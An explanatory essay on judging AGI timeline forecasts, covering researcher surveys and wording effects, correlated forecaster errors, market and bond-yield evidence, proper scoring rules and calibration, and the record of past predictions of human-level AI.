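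Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three points. They then average everyone's curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, so the years in the table aren't the answer of a typical researcher. If half the researchers thought HLMI 90% likely by 2047 and the other half thought it 10% likely, the average would be 50%, although nobody believed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require the analyst's judgement.

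Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and people with strong views about AGI may have been keener to answer. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts guarded against this in 2023 by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paying respondents $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. AI Impacts did find that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others but were less likely to respond, which would make the survey's dates too late.

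People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses, so the survey may miss many people who have seen the most advanced systems.

A smaller poll from October 2026 gives a very different picture. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Some of them may expect the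 breakthrough soon, but others may not have compared their two answers.

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts defines the full automation of labor as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116.

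Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but few people are likely to expect enough disruption to explain such a large gap. Question order may matter more. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine performing surgery probably has more obstacles in mind than someone who has read only the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question.

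That might make the later date more thoughtful. It might also make it too late, if respondents fixed on one especially awkward job.

AI Impacts also asked the timing questions in two forms. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a settled view should give equivalent answers to both, because the answers are points on the same probability curve. But in 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the group asked for years, and after 34 in the group asked for probabilities. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

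The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people answering opinion polls mostly form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than report one they already hold. AI researchers asked about 2047 may be doing the same, since most have given the subject little thought. Estimates of rare events can be even less stable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning.

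Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* criticises the 2023 answers for contradicting each other. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI. Zvi thinks this makes no sense, because a machine that works completely differently from people and beats them at everything is unlikely to beat them only slightly. The answer isn't strictly contradictory, since "better" doesn't entail "vastly better". But it is hard to reconcile with the roughly even odds the median respondent gave that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to that argument, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years.

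AI Impacts accepts that the answers are inconsistent and recommends treating them as rough estimates. They can still support weaker claims than "AGI in 2047". Even on the question that produced the latest dates, researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, so as a group they didn't rule it out for the next few decades. Changes over time are also more reliable than any single date, because AI Impacts repeats nearly identical questions. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, and even the more cautious form of the question in 2023 produced an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022. But when AI Impacts asked again in the 2020s about 18 narrower tasks from its 2016 survey, researchers expected 15 of them to take longer than before.

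When members of an expert panel predict each other's opinions, their answers can be mistaken for the probability of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two differ because a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

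### How many opinions a thousand forecasts are worth

Averaging opinions removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors people share. If a hundred people have set their watches by the same slow clock, asking all of them for the time is no better than asking one.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, so that each has the same expected squared error, σ², and any two have errors with correlation r. Assume also that they have no bias that would show up whatever the circumstances. The expected squared error of their average is

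σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With unrelated errors, the average of m forecasts has an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasts the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A thousand forecasts at r = 0.2 are worth 1,000/200.8, or about 5. Adding more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

| Number of forecasts | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
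|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody can calculate r for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors are known, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. Researchers read the same papers and try the same chatbots, and they would all be wrong in the same direction if current methods lack some essential idea. Disagreement among them doesn't rule this out, because forecasts of 2035 and 2070 can both be much too early.

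A survey's size is therefore weak evidence that the date it forecasts is accurate. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before, and the confidence interval around its forecast was narrower. Grace and colleagues explain that the interval narrowed because they knew more precisely what the average researcher thinks, and that researchers' views hadn't converged. The interval doesn't measure how far the average researcher might be from the truth.

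The problem is worse in small communities whose members defer to each other. Suppose Ann studies the evidence and settles on 2031 for AGI. Bob, who respects Ann, moves his own date from 2045 to 2035. Carol respects them both and adopts 2033. Ann then sees that Bob and Carol roughly agree with her and becomes more confident. Each has behaved sensibly, but the group now has three dates and little more evidence than Ann started with. To avoid this, each of them could publish two dates, one based only on their own evidence and one that also takes account of everyone else's views. Outsiders could then average the first dates without counting Ann's evidence three times.

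People who forecast AGI for a living form a small community. Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for help with their research, and Sarma and colleagues thank both of them for feedback on the RAND report. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the surveys, and Cotra and Davidson produced their models as reports for it. Three publications from these people are therefore unlikely to contain three fully separate judgements, although these ties don't show that anyone copied a date.

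Most of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys are outside that community, so their errors are more independent of it, but they also know less about the question. It is hard to find many opinions that are both independent and well considered.

### When several methods agree

Sarma and colleagues say that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal". They add that all these methods have serious limitations.

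The methods are not independent, because they overlap a great deal in the evidence they draw on and the mistakes they make. People who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models. Modellers use judgement to choose the inputs they can't measure, and their judgement is shaped by the same news as everyone else's. If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.5, the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods.

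The timing of the shift also suggests a common cause. The surveys' HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT persuaded survey respondents, traders and modellers, their agreement shows that many people found it impressive. ChatGPT may well have been good evidence that AGI was closer than they had thought, but a reader who has already taken it into account shouldn't adjust their forecast again for each group that reacted to it.

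The methods agree much less on the date itself. The model medians that Grace and colleagues collect range from 2052 for biological anchors to after 3000 for a model based on insights. The median for copying a human brain in software is 2064.

Agreement among forecasters would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately, without seeing each other's results. A funder could arrange that by giving several teams the same question and definition, and publishing all their answers on the same day.

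### Insiders and outsiders

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI agents to go from helping with AI research to doing it by themselves. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

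The company researchers' private evidence could explain the difference, but so could self-selection, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on investors sharing that expectation. Interviews can't show which of these explanations is right, or how much each contributes.

A reader can estimate how much a financial interest weakens a forecast as evidence. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and then a chief executive announces that he expects it by 2030. She thinks he would be 90% likely to say so if AGI were coming by then, and 60% likely if it weren't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 27%. If he had nothing to sell and would be only 15% likely to say so if AGI weren't coming by then, the ratio would be 6 and her estimate would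 rise to 60%.

For the same reason, statements against interest are valuable. An executive who admits while raising money that his company's newest model is disappointing is probably telling the truth.

People outside AI companies have interests too. A professor who has spent her career on an alternative to language models would benefit if language models stalled, and people who raise money to reduce the dangers of AI may benefit if AGI seems near. Their incentives are usually smaller than a company founder's, but readers should ask about them in the same way.

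Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. To have the best evidence, such an institution would still need to inspect companies' internal results, but without giving the companies a veto over what it publishes.

Most superforecasters have no stake in AI, but they earned their reputations mainly on political questions that were settled within months or a few years. A habit that works well on those questions, such as assuming that things will mostly stay as they are, could mislead them about a fast-changing technology. It could also protect them from the excitement that affects people in the field.

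Metaculus updates its estimates continually, unlike a survey taken every year or two. But its users are mostly self-selected, and they can usually see the crowd's estimate before giving their own. A user with no strong opinion can stay close to that estimate, which raises the number of forecasters without adding much information. Metaculus also pays no winnings, so on a question that may not resolve for decades, users have little reason beyond pride to work hard on their answers.

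### What market prices can show

Markets give people a reason to work harder on their forecasts, because a trader who knows that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. Her trades also reveal some of what she knows. But this incentive works badly for distant events.

Suppose a contract pays one dollar in nine years if AGI has arrived by then, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth about 70 cents today, so a trader who gives AGI a 50% chance should pay at most 35 cents for the contract. She should also pay at most 35 cents for the opposite contract, which pays if AGI hasn't arrived. If the exchange sells the pair for a dollar, she has no reason to hold either contract to the end while the AGI contract trades between 35 and 65 cents. A price of 40 cents might therefore reflect any probability from fairly low to above 50%. An exchange can narrow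 this range by paying interest on deposits, but it can't change the fact that winnings may be worthless to the trader if AGI kills her or makes everyone extremely rich.

In "AGI and the EMH" (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used that problem to infer traders' expectations from bond prices. The title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect available information. People save because they expect money to be useful later. If they expected AI to make them very rich, an extra dollar in the future would matter less to them, and if they expected AI to kill them, it wouldn't matter at all. In both cases they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

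A standard economic formula gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth rate of people's consumption, ρ measures how impatient they are, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below that. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets didn't expect either kind of transformative AI within thirty years.

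Bond yields are much stronger evidence against a certainty of AGI than against a moderate probability of it. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in thirty years, and there is a 10% chance that AI will have made the payment worthless to its owner by then. Buyers should pay about 10% less for the bond, which raises a 3% yield by only about 0.36 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by about 2.4 points. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose by more than two points between the end of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Ordinary movements of that size would hide the effect of a 10% chance of AGI, and even the effect of a 50% chance would be easy to mistake for something else.

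Critics also question whether AGI would push rates up as the formula implies. The formula represents everyone as one average consumer. If people expect AI to enrich shareholders and take workers' jobs, workers may save more now, which would push rates down. People may also save more to own as much capital as possible before AGI arrives, because capital might earn enormous returns afterwards. They would probably prefer shares in AI companies to government bonds, though.

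Another objection is that traders may not have thought about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can answer that anyone who sees the mistake could bet on higher rates and profit as soon as other traders see it too, without waiting for AGI. But an investor who made that bet could lose money for years before the others caught on, and most investment managers would have lost their jobs by then. A few well-informed people also can't move the price of government debt far. The price reflects the opinions of a huge number of investors, but if most of them get their ideas about AI from the same newspapers, their errors are correlated, just as the researchers' are.

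Share prices and investment seem to support the opposite conclusion from bonds. Sarma and colleagues describe the money going into AI as informed bets by people who will lose money if they are wrong. The spending is therefore better evidence than an interview, but it only shows what investors expect to earn. A company that expected only a large market for programming tools and office assistants would buy many of the same chips.

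## Calibration, scoring and what they can show

People who rely on someone else's date for AGI need a way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. One forecast is rarely enough to judge by, but they can score a forecaster's predictions on many questions against what happened and average the scores.

### Marking a forecast

The most common mark is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The scorer writes the outcome x as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares its distance from the forecast f:

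Brier score = (f − x)²

A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. If f is the probability given to an event, the score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. In his lecture slides, the statistician Gneiting traces it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. The two scores differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. If she gives no chance at all to something that then happens, her Brier score for that question is 1, but her logarithmic score is infinite, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward.

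Both scores are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, this means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting what she really believes. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose she believes the probability is p but reports q. She expects the event to happen with probability p, so her expected score is

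p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p), because it doesn't contain q. The other term is zero if she reports q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

Some scores that look sensible lack this property. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a handout for a weather-forecasting course, considers the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected score of 0.48, and one who says 0% has 0.40. Ranking forecasters by this score therefore encourages them to exaggerate. A proper score can also encourage exaggeration if only the winner of a tournament gets a prize, because a forecaster may then care more about a small chance of coming first than about her average score.

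### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 40 of 100 questions resolve yes. Forecaster A says 40% every time. Forecaster B sorts the questions into a likely group of 40, 32 of which resolve yes, and an unlikely group of 60, 8 of which resolve yes. Forecaster C sorts them the same way but is overconfident.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the likely 40 | Forecast for the unlikely 60 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
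| A | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| B | 80% | 13.3% | 0.133 |
| C | 95% | 2% | 0.150 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, because events happened exactly as often as they forecast. But A's forecasts didn't show which events to expect. B had better discrimination, since she gave higher probabilities to the events that happened.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two qualities. Put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. For group k, let wₖ be its share of the questions, fₖ the forecast, and oₖ the fraction that came true. Let o be the fraction of all the questions that came true. Then

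Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures discrimination. The last term depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both sums are zero for A, so she scores 0.24. B's discrimination is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.133 − 0.4)², or 0.107, which lowers her score to 0.133. C discriminates as well as B, but miscalibration adds 0.017 to C's score. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), every proper score splits this way, and a better-informed forecaster does better on discrimination.

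C is badly calibrated but still far more useful than A. A reader who has seen C's record can treat her 95% as 80% and her 2% as 13%, but no such correction can extract information from A's forecasts. Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather forecasts: statisticians can fix poor calibration afterwards but not poor discrimination. The reader can also correct C's forecasts while results are still coming in, by replacing each one with how often the event has happened so far when she gave the same number. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that, in the long run, this removes the error due to her miscalibration and keeps her discrimination.

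The example also shows a gap in the reliabilist account of justified forecasts. If good calibration is enough to make a process reliable, then A's process is perfectly reliable, and A's 40% is as justified as any forecast could be. To avoid this conclusion, a reliabilist needs to require discrimination as well.

A forecaster can also get credit for discrimination too easily. Murphy's formula compares her with someone who always gives the overall frequency, which is easy to beat when the data have a trend. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, when summers were getting warmer. When he compared the forecasts with a simple prediction based on the previous summer's temperature instead of the long-run average, their measured discrimination fell by nearly half. AI benchmark scores rise much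 more steeply than temperatures, so a forecaster should have to beat a simple extrapolation to get credit for insight.

### Scoring a whole timeline

A timeline gives a probability for every date, so a scorer can treat it as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by 2028, 80% by 2029 and 100% by 2030, and it arrives in 2028. The right answers were no, no, yes, yes and yes. Adding up the five Brier scores gives

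0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.30.

With steps much shorter than a year, this sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and describes as strictly proper. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, the score is

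∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt.

The score has the same units as the thing forecast, so here it is 0.30 years. Someone who was certain of 2029 would score 1 year, because she missed by a year. For a benchmark, the scorer does the same with every possible result from 0 to 100, and the score is in points.

The logarithmic score of a timeline depends only on the probability it gave to the year in which the event happened. Two forecasters who gave that year the same probability get the same score, even if one put the rest of her probability on neighbouring years and the other put it on the 2060s. The ranked probability score gives more credit for probability on nearby years than on distant ones, which is usually what readers want.

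Timelines for AGI often leave some probability that it never arrives. If a forecaster gives "never" 10% and AGI arrives in 2040, every later year adds at least 0.1² to her score, and the total grows without limit. The scorer therefore has to choose a final year, preferably before anyone knows the result. A timeline is also only one test of the forecaster, however many yearly questions it contains, because a single arrival date resolves them all.

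### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A needed to know that about 40% of the questions would resolve yes. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster doesn't need even that. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can make her forecasts as well calibrated as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A weather forecaster who wants to guarantee that she is well calibrated has to choose her forecasts partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather and knew her method could make it rain whenever she was about to say less than 50%, and keep it dry whenever she was about to say 50% or more. It would then rain every time she said 30% and never when she said 70%.

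Foster and Vohra (2011) give a proof based on this game in *Calibration*. Suppose the opponent had to announce in advance the odds he would use each day, given the weather so far. The forecaster could report those odds, rounded to one of a fixed list of numbers, and over a long enough period she would be calibrated apart from a small rounding error. So she has a good reply to any strategy he announces. The minimax theorem implies that in a game like this, neither player loses by announcing a randomised strategy first. She must therefore have a single randomised strategy that keeps her calibrated against every possible sequence of weather.

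Well-calibrated forecasters of AI may still know something about it. The strategy requires a long series of questions, and the forecaster must learn each answer before making the next forecast. But AI forecasters often answer dozens of questions before the first one resolves. If they are calibrated without knowing much, they more likely stayed near the usual frequency, as A did.

Calibration therefore can't certify expertise. Foster and Vohra report a broader result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. He proved that if a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can almost always pass it too.

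The Brier score avoids this problem only because it has no pass mark. An average of 0.2 would be excellent on questions that are nearly coin tosses and poor on easy ones, and a scorer usually doesn't know how predictable the questions were. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone. A published score for an AI forecaster therefore means little without a score for another forecaster, or at least for a simple rule, on the same questions at the same time.

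Calibration still protects people who act on forecasts from one kind of regret, as Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating*. Suppose a ministry always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, the ministry won't find afterwards that it would have done noticeably better by taking some other action every time the forecast was 70%. But it might have done far better with a forecaster who could tell which of those 70% events were more likely than others.

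### Detecting exaggerated small risks

Scoring works least well for very rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates every smaller risk. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

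These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Each one's average then depends mainly on which of the events she forecast happened, and this luck matters far more than the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out.

Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. When the true probability p is at least ε, F and G give the same forecast and get the same score. When p is below ε, two things can happen:

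- The event happens, with probability p, and G's logarithmic score is better by ln(ε/p).
- It doesn't happen, with probability 1 − p, and F's score is better by about ε − p.

Averaging over all values of p gives F an expected lead of ε²/4 per question. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For F to be ahead after N questions with 95% probability, her expected lead must be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

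N × ε²/4 ≥ 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4).

This gives N ≈ 11/ε², or about 108,000 questions instead of a hundred million. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 8/ε², or 81,000 instead of a trillion. These figures are rough, because only about five of the relevant rare events would happen in that many questions, but their order of magnitude is right.

The number falls again if the tester uses only questions where F and G disagree. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so about 1,100 questions of that kind would be enough. A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. If someone says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

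So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect such a fault from a forecaster's record. But their main worry about extinction estimates still holds, because nobody can collect 300 resolved questions about human extinction. A tester would have to use other rare events, such as bank failures or chemical plant accidents, and argue that someone who exaggerates those risks would also exaggerate the risk of extinction.

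A forecaster who says 1% may not be exaggerating. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is negligible and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is as high as one in ten. Her overall probability is 1%, and a proper score encourages her to report it.

### How many questions a record really contains

For more common events, the number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on how much they differ. B is so much better than A that about 15 questions like those in the example would give her a 95% chance of being ahead. Smaller differences need many more questions. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, one forecaster always says 50%, and another is always off by d. The better forecaster then needs about 2.7/d² questions for a 95% chance of being ahead. That is 68 questions if the other is off by 20 percentage points, 270 for 10 points, and about 1,100 for 5.

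Calibration is just as hard to judge from a few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten separate events a 70% chance, anywhere from five to nine of them could easily happen.

Small records can also make discrimination look better than it is. If a forecaster gives a different probability for each of twenty questions, every group in Murphy's formula contains one question, and the event's observed frequency there can only be 0 or 100%. The formula then gives her perfect discrimination, even if she chose her numbers at random. For a similar reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting the score of a finite sample overstates how well the forecasts would do after recalibration. To avoid this, scorers group nearby forecasts, such as those from 60% to 70%, but a record of twenty questions still leaves only a few in each group.

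All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of passing each of ten benchmarks by December. If all ten depend on whether one new training method works, they are effectively one question, and AI will pass either all of them or none. Her Brier score will be a very good 0.04 with probability 80% and a very bad 0.64 with probability 20%. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, the pass rate for the year will be 100% or 0%, not 80%.

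Real benchmarks are less strongly correlated than that. But the formula for combining correlated forecasts also works for correlated questions. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, ten questions still count as only about 1.8 independent ones.

The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters. When AI improves unexpectedly fast, whoever expected the fastest progress will have the most accurate forecasts for nearly every benchmark that year. That forecaster may have understood something the others missed, or may be an optimist who got lucky. It would help to compare forecasts over several years, including some when progress was slower than expected. It would also help to ask about outcomes with different causes, such as chip exports, company revenue and new laws, though these questions would partly test different skills.

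### From one year to twenty

Suppose a forecaster has done well on many one-year questions about benchmarks, even after a scorer allows for all of this. Her record is good reason to trust her forecasts of next year's benchmarks. Whether it is any reason to trust her forecast of AGI by 2046 depends on how far skill carries over from short forecasts to long ones, and there is little direct evidence about that.

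Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 (it was about 6.1 billion). But Open Philanthropy notes that even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may no longer exist when the date arrives. This problem is severe for AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, which is too soon to build up a ten-year record on them.

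Some of the scored evidence is discouraging. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's figures on ten-year forecasts of politics and markets made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave their good scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% happened. Pessimists gave their bad ones a 70% chance, but only 12% happened.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that long-range forecasting skill exists. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers.

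On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, and nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, measures how discrimination changed with the time span of the forecasts. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

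| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' ability to pick out future nuclear powers hardly declined over 25 years. That is strong evidence against the view that nobody can forecast that far ahead, but the sample was tiny. Four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Two of those cases, India and Pakistan, weren't independent, since Pakistan tested its weapons after India did in the same year. Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that the result may be a fluke.

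They favor an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, who thinks long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain technology and motives, which specialists can look for. Border changes have too many different causes for specialists to do the same. If AGI mainly needs more computing power and more of the current kind of research, its causes are fairly regular, and somebody who understands them today may be able to forecast it far in advance. If it needs an idea nobody has had yet, forecasting it is more like forecasting a border change.

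The nuclear result also concerns a different skill from forecasting AGI, which requires predicting when a single event will happen. The specialists could tell that Pakistan was more likely than Egypt to become a nuclear power. But someone could rank countries perfectly by that likelihood and still be wrong by decades about when each would get the bomb.

Long forecasts also magnify errors that are hard to detect in short ones. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and a forecaster thinks it is 4%. Over twenty years, the true chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and her estimate is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. It would take about 530 independent one-year questions to show with 95% confidence that a person who says 4% is doing worse than one who says 2%. Some people also misjudge how risk accumulates over time, and a record made only of one-year questions can't show that.

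A one-year record is even less useful for choosing between forecasters who agree about next year. One forecaster might give AGI by 2046 a 90% chance and another 20%, because they disagree about whether current methods will stop producing progress in the 2030s. If both predict the same benchmark scores for 2027, the actual scores won't favor either of them. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasters on questions about 2025 suggests that such cases are common.

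A longer record would help if it showed how quickly a forecaster's advantage over simple extrapolation shrinks as she forecasts further ahead. If the advantage is as large at five years as at one, that is some reason to trust her at ten. If it is gone by the third year, her skill probably lies in knowing about models that companies are about to release. A reader with only her one-year scores could reasonably rely on them for 2027 and give them some weight for 2030, but they are almost no help in choosing between 2040 and 2060.

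## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Many people who predicted human-level AI gave dates that have now passed. Since 2021, forecasters have also answered narrower questions about test scores and company revenue, which could be checked within a few years. Several groups have graded both kinds of forecast, sometimes including their own.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 were estimates of when AI would match human cognitive ability. Armstrong reduced each estimate to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and using his own judgment to interpret phrases like "within thirty years".

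The predictions often differed by fifty years. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong soon. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the joke seems to be wrong.

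Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, rests on a spreadsheet error that Grace (2016) discovered and described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Of the 62 predictions counted as expert, 34% fell in the 16-to-25-year range, against 39% of the 33 counted as non-expert. But the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's judgement without further reasons, and exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 didn't. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that they had misread the column.

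An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts counted as an expert. For example, the expert group included Brad Darrach, who wrote about the robot Shakey for *Life* magazine in 1970, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were in both groups.

Grace and her colleagues didn't have time to classify every forecaster properly and repeat the analysis. But they had already sorted the predictions into four rough groups, and Armstrong's figures for those groups point to a different conclusion.

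| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build AGI mostly expected it soon, while people outside the field mostly didn't, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because human-level AI hadn't yet arrived.

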